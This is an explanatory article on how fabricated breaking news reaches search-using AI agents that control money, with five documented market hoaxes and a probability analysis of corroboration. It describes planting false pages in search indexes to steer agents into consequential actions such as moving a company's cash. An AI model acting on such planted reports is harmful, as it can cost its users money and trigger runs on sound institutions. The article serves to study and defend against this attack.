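# Cross-source verification and action delays for AI agents reacting to breaking news

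## How false news reaches an AI agent, and four defenses against it

Cross-source verification and action delays are safeguards for AI systems that act on the news. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a large body of text, and they look up current events by searching the web or a news archive. A retrieval-using agent is a system that searches this way and then answers, forecasts or acts on what it finds. Sometimes the search returns a fabricated event, which is an invented event reported as news. Traders fell for such hoaxes long before language models existed, but an agent can fall for one in seconds, without supervision and with authority over real money.

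Take a company that keeps its operating cash, far more than deposit insurance covers, at one mid-sized bank. An agent manages the cash. It pays suppliers, watches the balances, follows the news about the bank, and may move everything to a second bank if the first gets into trouble. One Tuesday morning the agent reads that the bank has failed. The bank is fine. (The company and the bank are made up. The machinery is real.)

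### From publication to payment

Someone first has to publish the false story, which is not hard. Alongside the major publishers, commercial search indexes include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets, where anyone can publish (Zhang and Stadie, 2026, *One Fabrication Is Enough*).

Next a search engine has to find the page. The web has no central registry, so Google constantly looks for new pages with automated programs called crawlers, analyzes what they download and stores it in a large database called the index. Some pages don't make it through every stage. These steps find and sort documents, but none of them includes checking the story with the bank.

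Then the agent has to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* connects the company's Claude models to live web results. The model decides from its prompt when to search, Anthropic's servers run the search, and the results go back to the model, sometimes over several rounds. Recent events are one trigger for a search. OpenAI's *Web search* works in much the same way, and OpenAI's reasoning models can also open pages, search within them and refine the search as they read. Microsoft also offers a simpler mode, in which the model passes the user's question straight to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources. The cash agent searches for its bank's name every morning, and on this Tuesday the query matches the false story perfectly.

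Ranking determines which few of the matching pages the model sees. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that proprietary algorithms outside the agent developer's control rank pages on the open web, whereas a company that searches only its own document collection can audit it and remove a bad page. Search services for AI may rank passages as well as pages. Brave, which has its own web index, first finds the most relevant pages, then splits them into chunks and packs the best chunks into a compact format for a language model. A false article announcing a bank's failure is highly relevant to a search about that bank. It also has little competition, because no one is likely to publish an article saying the bank has not failed until the rumor reaches someone who can deny it.

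The selected passages enter the model's context, the text it can use while it works. Each result from Anthropic's tool includes a web address, a title and the date the site was last updated, but no field for where the publisher got the information. In newer versions of the tool, the model can write code that screens the results before it reads them, but the screening is for relevance.

The agent could now easily conclude that the bank is in trouble, because its job is to watch for such trouble and it has found a recent, specific article reporting it. Dong and colleagues describe the general hazard that agents treat search results as authoritative even though the results may be unreliable or open to manipulation. An agent may well notice that a story is weakly sourced, but this helps only if it has a rule for how that doubt should affect its decision. Zhang and Stadie describe a forecasting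 system whose supervising model can flag weak sourcing but has no rule for acting on it.

The last step is the transfer.

### Answering and acting

Many agents never take that last step, because they only answer questions and a person decides what to do. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's models in its own apps, tell the model to answer a question about a trade with facts the person can use to make their own decision, and to avoid confident recommendations. An agent can also express doubt in an answer, which it can't do in a wire transfer. If the cash agent tells the treasurer that one website reports a failure and that it found no confirmation, the treasurer can phone to check.

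A consequential action is a step that is costly or hard to undo, such as a trade, a payment or a public alert. An answer can lead to such an action, since people in a hurry tend to use whatever the system gives them. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page in its search results. When run, the code exposed the developer's private key, a secret that gives control over funds, and the developer lost about $2,500. Similarly, a forecast shown on a screen is only an answer, but feeding it to a trading program comes close to making a trade.

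### Why the model cannot check from memory

A treasurer who reads that the bank has failed can compare the report with yesterday's conversation with the branch. A language model's memory stops earlier, at the end of its training data. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's training data ends in June 2026, it was released on September 1, 2026, and it will be retired no earlier than September 2027. It was therefore missing two months of news at release, and will be missing at least 14 months by the time it retires. The cutoff date is approximate, but any later knowledge would still not include this morning's news. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish the date to warn users where answers become unreliable, and a model's actual knowledge may extend up to a few months past it.

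A model has no memory of events after its training data ends, so it can't use memory to confirm or contradict a report about them. Zhang and Stadie conclude that real and invented news about such events look alike to the model. For example, Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, reproduced a notice from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic states that it suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on July 1. The events were real, but they happened after the model's training data ends, and Anthropic explains in the notice that it is Claude's only source for them. If someone had put an invented story in the same place, the model would have had no memory that contradicted it.

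The model can judge whether a report is plausible. Its training data may cover the bank's existence, its condition at the cutoff and how regulators usually word a closure. That is enough to catch a clumsy invention, but not a careful one that matches all of this information. True news also often seems implausible. A year before an AI company withdrew its own models over export controls, many people would have found the idea far-fetched. A model that relies heavily on plausibility will therefore reject some of the most important true news.

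Anthropic tells Claude that it "often can't know either way" about news past its training cutoff, and that it should neither confirm nor deny such a claim without a search. This is sensible but circular, because the false story reached the agent through a search.

### Why many agents can err at once

AI agents often draw on the same search indexes, so one false page can mislead many of them. Brave claims that it supplies live search data to most of the ten leading language models, and that some of them rely on its index alone. One of its executives told the trade publication MediaPost that the AI developers Cohere and Mistral are major customers. The overlap is only partial, however. The analytics firm Peec traced ChatGPT's results to OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers, though these may not all have separate indexes, since by Peec's account at least two of them scrape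 Google.

A false page that ranks well in a widely used index can thus reach many agents within minutes, and the agents are likely to read it in similar ways. Agents that run on the same underlying model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then looks like reliability, a problem that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls "monoculture collapse." Mixing models from rival developers may help less than expected. One reason, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is that all the major models learned from large and overlapping portions of the public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the broader idea, algorithmic monoculture, in 2021, when they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user separately and still make everyone's failures coincide.

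For a bank, the danger is that many agents react at the same time. Banks lend out most of their deposits and cannot repay everyone in one morning. If the agents of two hundred companies read the same false story at 9:10 and move their money elsewhere by 9:15, the story may come true. An agent that looks for confirmation at 9:20 will find heavy withdrawals, a falling share price and new articles about both, all caused by the false story.

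### The four defenses

Corroboration is support for a claim from at least one further report that gathered its information separately. By 9:30 the cash agent may find the bank's failure on six websites, but if five of them reworked the first, the agent has one report and five copies. A copy is any report derived from an earlier one, whether reprinted, edited or reworded. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trace reports back to their "evidence root", the original point at which somebody gathered the information, and use "false corroboration" for several links that lead to a single root. A notice from the deposit insurer would be a second root, and so would a reporter who had reached the bank's chief executive. Software struggles to tell roots apart. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in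 *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, explain that a program can measure how similar two texts are and use that to estimate whether one derives from the other, but this doesn't establish whether the two publishers did separate reporting or whether the claim is true. A copy detector also can't identify coordinated fakes, which are false reports that one party places on several outlets so that they look independent, if each is written from scratch.

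A simpler check is whether the publisher is on an allowlist, a list of the only sources an agent may use. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let developers restrict searches to chosen web domains, up to 100 of them in OpenAI's case. The treasurer might approve the deposit insurer, the central bank and a couple of news agencies, and a false story on an unknown site would then never reach the model. The list doesn't protect against a mistake or a break-in at an approved outlet, and it also shuts out the local newspaper that is first to report a real closure.

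Approving sources helps little if anyone can use an approved name, so provenance checks test whether an item really came from the publisher it names. Provenance is a record of who published an item and how it was changed. A publisher can sign this record cryptographically, using a secret key to create a signature that others can check but cannot forge without the key. C2PA is an open technical standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files. Suppose the bank-failure story arrives as a screenshot with a famous news agency's logo on it. A valid signature would tie the image to the agency, and a failed check would be a reason to distrust it. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because honest publishers do not sign everything. A valid signature confirms only the item's origin, so a story that the agency got wrong would still pass the check.

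The remaining defense is a holding period, a set wait between reading a report and acting on it. The cash agent reads the story at 9:10, alerts the treasurer, and may not move the money before 10:10. The wait is useful because a false report about a public event tends to provoke a response. The bank or the regulator may deny it, or reporters may call and find the branches open. During that hour, the agent can search again and the treasurer can call the bank. If nobody checks again before 10:10, the holding period only delays the mistake by an hour.

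### False acceptance and false rejection

If the agent moves the cash when the bank is sound, it makes a false acceptance, which means it acts on an event that did not happen. The company pays fees, may lose interest on deposits it broke early, and has to explain the move to its bank. If the bank really has failed and the agent dismisses the report, it makes a false rejection, which means it does not act on an event that did happen. The company may then be unable to access its cash on payday.

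Agents that only answer questions can also make the second error and reject true news. Willison notes that the instructions for an earlier Claude model, version 4.6, had to state explicitly that Donald Trump was the current president. Without that statement, the model would deny it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

Stricter rules generally reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *A* the cost of moving the cash for nothing, and *R* the cost of leaving it in a bank that has failed. Moving has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and staying has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Moving is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If a needless transfer costs $50,000 and a missed failure costs $2 million,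 the threshold is about 2.4 percent.

On those invented figures, the company should move its money even if it considers the report almost certainly false. This is uncomfortable for anyone designing defenses, because a forger only has to raise a small doubt. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the bank and its other depositors if two hundred companies move their money at once for the same reason. If a needless transfer also cost $2 million, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

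A holding period makes errors harder to count, because an agent that waits an hour and then moves the money has not refused to act. But if the regulator freezes the accounts at 9:40, while the agent is waiting, the company is no better off than if the agent had refused.

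## Case reports: false headlines that moved markets

Traders and trading programs have bought and sold on false headlines. Five such episodes are documented well enough to follow almost minute by minute: a hacked news account in 2013, a bogus takeover filing in 2015, a forged press release about the French construction group Vinci in 2016, another about Walmart in 2021, and a rumor about US tariffs in 2025. Times below are in Paris time for Vinci and Eastern time for the rest.

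### A hacked news account

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injured president. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell more than 150 points, or about 1 percent. The S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate cited by KQED. Oil also fell, and traders moved money into government bonds. By about 1:13, the Associated Press (2013) reported, stocks, bonds and oil were trading about where they had been before the tweet.

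AP could deny the report quickly because it had other channels. It disowned the tweet from its corporate communications account, and its White House reporter told colleagues at the daily briefing that hackers had posted it. The press secretary then told them that he had just been with the president, who was fine, according to The Washington Times (2013). The tweet stayed up longer than the panic lasted. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

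DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, the feed that other newsrooms use as source material. A trader who had checked the wire would have had good reason to doubt the message.

### A takeover bid from nobody

On May 14, 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, claiming it had offered $18.75 a share for the cosmetics company Avon, whose stock had closed at $6.67 the day before. The document appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public filings database, at 11:35 a.m., according to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. News wires sent word of the offer to their trading customers. In the next 25 minutes, traders "human and otherwise" (The Japan Times, 2015) exchanged about $91 million of Avon stock in 19,941 trades. The price rose from $6.60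 to $8 and was back at about $7.20 by noon, with automatic trading halts along the way.

The price started falling well before Avon denied anything. Around noon, people worked out that neither PTG nor its supposed law firm existed at the addresses in the filing, according to the New York Times' *A Phantom Offer Sends Avon's Shares Surging* (2015). The Wall Street Journal reported at 12:34 that Avon suspected a hoax, and Avon confirmed this at about 1:00. The forger had copied text from the website of TPG, a real private equity firm, and forgot to change the name in two places. Even at its peak the stock was far below the $18.75 offer, which suggests that most traders never fully believed it.

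The filing was still on EDGAR the next day. Primack (2015), in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care*, quotes an SEC spokesman who called the database "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate." The SEC (2015) later traced the filing to Bulgaria and alleged that one trader had made about $5,000 from it.

### A forged press release, and then a forged denial

The French market regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, investigated the Vinci hoax and set out the sequence to the second in its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). At 4:05 p.m. on November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office and other news agencies received an email that looked like a Vinci press release. The 590-word release said the company had found serious irregularities in its accounts, would report a loss and had fired its finance director. Bloomberg published its first headline at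 4:06:04 and nine more by 4:07, before either of the two journalists responsible had finished reading the release. Other agencies then repeated the story. Vinci's shares fell 18.28 percent in eight minutes.

At 4:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned the two journalists that someone had sent Bloomberg a fake Vinci release in 2014. He checked the new release and saw that its web domain was not Vinci's. At 4:10 Bloomberg reached a Vinci spokesman, who denied the story, and at 4:14:07 Bloomberg began publishing corrections. At 4:27 a second forged Vinci email arrived, denouncing the first. Vinci's real denial appeared on its website at 5:02. The shares recovered most of their loss and closed 3.78 percent down, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021).

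Bloomberg had software that checked where emails came from and marked unknown senders in red. But Bloomberg had registered addresses for only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them, so a genuine Vinci release would have set off the same warning as the fake. A journalist could also dismiss the warning with one click.

The regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million for spreading news that it ought to have known was false. Nobody had verified the release, although such serious news, arriving while the market was open, called for extra care. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the fine punished the victim of a skilled forgery (*Lettre de soutien apporté à Bloomberg*, 2021). The forgers had built a close copy of Vinci's website, other reputable outlets had also fallen for the release, and Bloomberg was the first to correct it.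 The forgery may well have been skilled, but once somebody had doubts, Bloomberg exposed it in about two minutes. The appeal court cut the fine to €3 million because the regulator should have given weight to the speed of the correction (Bloomberg News, *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release*, 2021). France's Cour de cassation upheld that amount (*Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets*, 2024). Investigators never identified the forgers.

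### A paid announcement

On the morning of September 13, 2021, GlobeNewswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, sent a fake announcement that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Reuters, U.S. News & World Report and the trade site CoinDesk all repeated it. CoinDesk reported in a post-mortem, which Cryptonewz (2021) republished, that somebody had opened a GlobeNewswire account in Walmart's name using a look-alike domain, and that the fake was the account's first release.

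Litecoin rose more than 33 percent, to a peak of $233.44, after a fake press release announced that Walmart had partnered with the cryptocurrency. Walmart told CNBC that the release was fake, and The Block reported the denial at 10:23 a.m. (*Walmart has not partnered with Litecoin, despite reports*, 2021). By 11:06, Litecoin was trading below its price at the start of the day (Morris, *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin*, 2021). GlobeNewswire withdrew the release and blamed a fraudulent user account.

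The press release appeared to quote Walmart's chief executive and also cited Litecoin's creator, Charlie Lee. Someone skimming it would have thought two organizations agreed, but one forger had written both parts. Lee told The Block that the news was fake.

### A rumor with no known author

At about 8:30 a.m. on April 7, 2025, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett said the president would decide. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstructs what followed. At 10:11 Hammer Capital, a small X account, posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A minute later traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. At 10:13 the account Walter Bloomberg, which has over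 800,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg, copied the post. CNBC read the headline on air by 10:15 and put it in a banner, and at 10:19 Reuters sent an alert crediting CNBC.

Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose over 7 percent and then lost nearly all of that gain. The White House called the report fake news within minutes of the Walter Bloomberg post, according to Lead Stories' *NO EVIDENCE Trump Was Prepared To Pause Tariffs On All But China* (2025). PolitiFact reported that CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes of its first report. Reuters formally withdrew its alert at 12:28.

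Neither CNBC nor Reuters had separate confirmation, and both later acknowledged this. A CNBC spokesperson told NBC News that the network had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves," and Reuters said it had drawn its story from CNBC's headline. CNBC's anchors had seen prices jump, looked for a reason and found the rumor, which had probably caused the jump. An agent that treats a rally as evidence for a headline would make the same mistake. One anchor said on air that the network was still trying to find the source, but the banner carried no such caveat, so software that read only the banner would have missed it.

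The sources that the accounts credited don't reveal where the headline originated either. Walter Bloomberg claimed to have seen the news on Reuters, but Reuters sent its alert six minutes after the account posted. Hammer Capital credited CNBC and Reuters, which reported the headline four and eight minutes after Hammer Capital did. It later claimed that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. NBC News could not establish who started it.

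### The timelines compared

| Incident | First publication | Repeated by | Price move | First denial | Recovery | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP account, April 2013 | 1:07 p.m., Twitter | About 4,000 retweets | Dow down about 1% | Within 10 minutes | By about 1:13 p.m. | Press accounts blame headline-reading software |
| Avon, May 2015 | 11:35 a.m., EDGAR | News wires | $6.60 to $8 | 12:34 p.m. (press report); about 1:00 p.m. (Avon) | $7.20 by noon, $7.07 at the close | Suspected |
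| Vinci, November 2016 | 4:06 p.m., Bloomberg | Other news agencies | Down 18.28% | 4:10 p.m. by phone, in print from 4:14 | Closed down 3.78% | Not established |
| Walmart–Litecoin, September 2021 | Morning, GlobeNewswire | Reuters, U.S. News, CoinDesk | Up more than 33% | By 10:23 a.m. | Gain gone by 11:06 a.m. | Not established |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | 10:11 a.m., X | Walter Bloomberg, CNBC, Reuters | S&P 500 up over 7% | Within minutes | Nearly all of the gain gone after the denial | Likely, share unknown |

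The evidence in the last column is the weakest. For the AP hack, The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* relays a Wall Street Journal account that attributes the market move to trading software that monitors headlines. For the tariff rumor, NBC News notes that many investors trade through programs that scan text for signals to buy or sell. For Avon, there is little beyond a joke, repeated by Fortune (2015), that the scheme could only have fooled computers. The speed of the moves makes it plausible that machines played a large role, but these accounts don't separate automated trades from human ones.

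### Which rules would have helped

Suppose an agent was reading all of these outlets and would have traded as soon as its rules allowed. The table below gives a verdict on five possible rules. These verdicts are inferences from the timelines, and they depend on how the rules are set up:

- **Two outlets:** the agent acts once two news organizations have reported the claim.
- **Two evidence roots:** it acts once two reports have gathered their information separately.
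- **Allowlist:** it accepts the large agencies and broadcasters, their social media accounts, official filing systems and the established press-release wires.
- **Publisher signature:** it accepts only items that one of those publishers has signed in its own publishing system, for which a stolen social media password would not be enough.
- **30-minute hold:** it waits 30 minutes from first reading the report, searches again, and acts unless it finds a denial or correction.

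| Incident | Two outlets | Two evidence roots | Allowlist | Publisher signature | 30-minute hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP account | Probably stops it | Stops it | Fails | Stops it | Stops it |
| Avon | Fails | Stops it | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Vinci | Fails | Stops it | Fails | Fails | Stops it |
| Walmart–Litecoin | Fails | Stops it | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Tariff pause | Fails from 10:19 | Stops it | Fails from 10:15 | Fails from 10:15 | Stops it |

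Counting outlets works poorly as a check because a second newsroom adds little if it hasn't checked the story itself. In the tariff case, waiting for a second outlet would have delayed the agent by four minutes, the time between CNBC's report and the Reuters alert.

The evidence-root rule gets a perfect score, but this is partly hindsight. The events never happened, so no honest reporter could have found separate evidence of them. An agent would have had to work out at the time that Reuters was relying on CNBC, and CNBC on a post on X. The first link was easy to find because Reuters credited CNBC openly, but the second was much harder.

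The rule can also stop the agent from acting on true news, because many genuine announcements have only one root. If Vinci had found a hole in its accounts, the first news would probably have been a single press release, and every early story would have copied it. Two days after the false tariff report, Trump himself announced a 90-day pause on many of the new tariffs, though not for China. Because the announcement came from him alone, a rule that required two roots would have kept the agent from acting on true news that closely resembled Monday's rumor. A sensible version would let the agent accept a statement from whoever has the power to decide the matter, provided it can confirm that the statement is theirs. A phone call to a number the company already has on file would be enough.

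Hackers got past the allowlist in the AP case by taking over a listed account. In the Walmart case, GlobeNewswire accepted a false customer and carried its press release without being hacked. EDGAR similarly accepted a false filer. Removing press-release wires from the list helps less than expected, because better-known outlets also carry their text. According to Cryptonewz, AP distributes some GlobeNewswire releases automatically. Zhang and Stadie cite earlier cases in which fabricated releases moved prices. A narrower list could have blocked the false AP message, which appeared on Twitter but not on the agency's wire. But any plausible list of financial news sources would include at least one of Reuters and Bloomberg.

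A publisher's signature would have stopped the AP tweet for the same reason. In the other four cases the publisher did publish the item, so the signature would have been valid. The agent could instead require a signature from the company that the news is about. That would have caught the Vinci and Walmart releases, if those companies signed everything they issued. It fits the other two cases poorly, because a hostile takeover bid doesn't come from its target and a rumor about an adviser's remarks has no obvious signer. When few companies take part, as with Bloomberg's sender check, the warning also appears so often that people learn to click past it.

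The 30-minute hold clearly works in three cases, but for Avon it would have ended at 12:05, before the Wall Street Journal's report and the company's denial, so an agent that searched only for a denial would have bought the stock. An agent that looked up the bidder might have found that it didn't seem to exist. For Walmart, the outcome depends on when the agent first read the release, because an agent that started the wait before about 9:50 could have finished it before The Block published the denial. In the Vinci case, the hold works only if the agent accepts Bloomberg's correction, since the company's statement took almost an hour. An agent that waits for denials also has to authenticate them. The forged denial of 4:27 p.m. did little harm because the story it denied was false, but a forged denial of a true report could make an agent ignore a real emergency.

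Waiting also hurts some users more than others. If the Avon offer had been real, the stock would probably have jumped close to $18.75 within minutes, and a trader who waited half an hour would have missed most of the gain. The treasurer with cash in a troubled bank isn't racing other buyers, though other depositors may withdraw their money first.

### What these cases leave out

All five hoaxes worked, at least for a few minutes, which is why they were recorded. Failed hoaxes leave far fewer records. The regulator's decision mentions the fake Vinci release of 2014 only because a journalist remembered it two years later. In 2012, a filing much like the Avon one announced a takeover of Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory. The price rose just 4.6 percent, the company warned that the offer looked dubious, and the trader whom the SEC later accused did not sell, according to Courthouse News. Nobody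 knows how many other hoaxes failed because an editor made a phone call, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often hoaxes succeed or how often ordinary checks stop them.

The sizes of the price moves are also hard to interpret. On the day of the tariff rumor, stocks were already swinging violently and had begun to recover from their morning lows before the first post appeared, so the rumor can't account for all of the rise.

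The cases also don't properly test coordinated fakes. The Vinci forgers came closest, with a copied website and a second email, but no one placed several separately written reports in different outlets. The evidence-root rule's perfect record therefore covers only fairly simple attacks.

These stories were also easy to refute in a sentence, since the president was fine and Walmart had no deal. Other false reports are much harder to refute. In 2018 a false report that the real estate company Farmland Partners had made up much of its earnings cut its share price by over 40 percent in one day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. A company accused of fraud will deny it whether or not it is guilty, so an agent would have learned very little from a denial within 30 minutes.

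Most of the traders in these cases were people or older trading programs, not language models. The older programs scan for keywords and can trade within a fraction of a second. A language model is slower but can read a whole filing, so it might have noticed that Avon's bidder had got its own name wrong. But it might also have accepted the Vinci release, which was well written and named the company's real executives and auditors.

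## Theory: what a second source adds

Requiring a second evidence root would have stopped all five hoaxes, but a second outlet would have done little against most of them. Probability theory explains why, and also shows that there is a limit to how much agreeing reports can prove, however many there are.

### Independent reports

Suppose the cash agent checks a fixed set of outlets for news that its bank has failed. Let *h* be the chance that an outlet reports a failure if the bank has failed, and *f* the chance that it reports one if the bank has not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The agent starts with its odds from before reading anything and multiplies them by *h* / *f* for each outlet that carries the story. This is correct only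 if the outlets are independent, meaning that whether or not the bank has failed, a report in one outlet does not make a report in another more likely.

If the starting probability is 0.001, *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01 (illustrative values, not measurements), the starting odds are 1 to 999 and each report multiplies them by 80. One report raises the probability of a failure to 7.4 percent, two raise it to 86.5 percent and three to 99.8 percent.

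An outlet's silence is also evidence, and multiplies the odds by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*), or about 0.2. An agent that searches until it finds two reports and ignores the outlets that had none will therefore be overconfident.

### One cause behind every report

The news agencies that reported Vinci's accounting scandal did not make separate mistakes. One forged email lay behind all of them. To allow for this, let *c* be the chance that a single cause, such as a shared source or a coordinated campaign, makes every outlet carry the same false story. Otherwise the outlets err separately, as before. The chance that *k* outlets all report a failure that never happened is then

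P(*k* reports given no event) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*ᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows, but the first stays constant, so the total never falls below *c*. The chance that all *k* outlets report a real failure is at most 1, so their agreement can raise the odds by at most a factor of 1/*c*, no matter how large *k* is.

The table compares the two assumptions, with *c* = 0.001 in the last column.

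| Outlets checked, all carrying the story | Probability of a real failure if the outlets are independent | Probability with a 0.1% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 33.9% |

The third report no longer helps because separate errors are already an unlikely explanation after two reports. The chance that two outlets err separately is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the chance of a common cause. If the story is false, a common cause is probably responsible, and it would have produced the third report as well. A real failure appears in all three outlets only 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for two. The third report is therefore slightly more likely if the story is a hoax than if the failure is real.

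The small drop from 36.8 to 33.9 percent deserves little weight, because true stories also have common causes. When a regulator closes a bank, most outlets copy the regulator's announcement. If half of all real failures reached every outlet this way, two reports would give 42.7 percent and three 43.1 percent, which is almost no change. The ceiling of 1/*c* would still apply.

The ceiling depends mostly on how *c* compares with the starting probability. Here a coordinated hoax is as likely as the event, so even unanimous reports can't raise the event's probability above about 50 percent. Nobody knows *c* for bank failures or takeovers. It is also unlikely to be constant, because forgers choose their targets, and the stories that move the most money are the most tempting to fake.

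Whether a second report matters to the treasurer depends on the costs. If a needless transfer is cheap and the threshold for moving the cash is 2.4 percent, a single report is enough in either column, so corroboration doesn't change the decision. If the threshold is 50 percent, two independent reports are enough, but no number of reports is enough when they share the common cause.

A better option is evidence that the common cause can't affect. Suppose that after two reports the treasurer phones the deposit insurer. Whether or not someone is running a campaign on the web, the insurer would confirm a real failure 80 percent of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 1 percent of the time. A confirmation would raise the probability that the failure is real from 36.8 to 97.9 percent. A third website's report would instead lower it to 33.9 percent.

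*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the same problem in other fields and derives the same formula for a computer that repeatedly tests whether a number is prime. More tests can make an ordinary error arbitrarily unlikely, but they can't do the same for a memory fault that makes the program accept every number. Another example has witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up that has a 1 percent chance of being badly biased. If the odds of guilt start out even, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Gunn and colleagues see some statistical sense in a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant whom the judges unanimously found guilty.

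The bank example has the same odd property. The probability is 56.4 percent if two outlets carry the story and the third is silent, but only 33.9 percent if all three carry it. The model assumes that a campaign reaches every outlet, so one silent outlet rules a campaign out. Building this inference into an agent would be a mistake, because a forger who knew about it would leave one outlet out of the campaign.

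### Outlets that sometimes copy

Most newsrooms copy some stories and check others, so they fall between fully independent sources and participants in a campaign. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how a layperson can judge between rival authorities, works out what a second opinion is worth when it may derive from the first. Its clearest case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

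The same reasoning works for news. Once the first outlet has reported the failure, a report in the second multiplies the odds by

P(second reports given first reports and event) / P(second reports given first reports and no event)

If the second outlet is equally likely to repeat the first whether the story is true or false, this ratio is 1 and the second report adds no evidence. This holds whether the outlet reprints all of an agency's stories or only 40 percent of them, chosen without regard to truth. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector."

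A newsroom that calls the bank before reprinting the story adds some evidence. If it runs 80 percent of the true stories and 40 percent of the false ones after checking, its report doubles the odds that the story is true, whereas a report from an independent outlet multiplies them by 80. Goldman allows that a second opinion based on the first can still count as evidence, provided its author would sometimes have caught the error.

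Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady thinks this matters for rumors as well as for experts. An editor who republishes only from reporters with good records is a copier who does add something, because the decision to republish is evidence about the reporter. But that evidence is useful only to a reader who doesn't already know the reporter's record, and the case still fits Goldman's formula, because such an editor is more likely to repeat a true story than a false one.

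Barnett, another philosopher, suggests asking whether the agreement was predictable. If anyone could have been certain beforehand that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of them believing it alone. An agent could apply this test without knowing how a newsroom works. If a site has carried every release from a particular wire service for the past year, the fact that it carried today's release adds no evidence that the release is true.

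Statisticians describe partial dependence among sources by calculating the smaller number of independent sources that would provide the same information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on the information from dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low." For numerical estimates, such as several analysts' figures for a bank's losses, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, then *k* sources are equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten analysts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more analysts can never raise that number above two.

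When several models check one story, their checks also count for less than the same number of independent checks. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine language models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Shared mistakes reveal copying

All of this assumes that the agent knows who copies whom, which publishers often don't disclose. Database researchers studied this question well before language models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, opens with false stories that had spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy that never happened.

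Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to infer copying between sources from the data alone. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two sources that work separately will often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake, so shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. In one of their settings, sources are wrong 20 percent of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. Under their formula, a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400, and a disagreement divides them by five.

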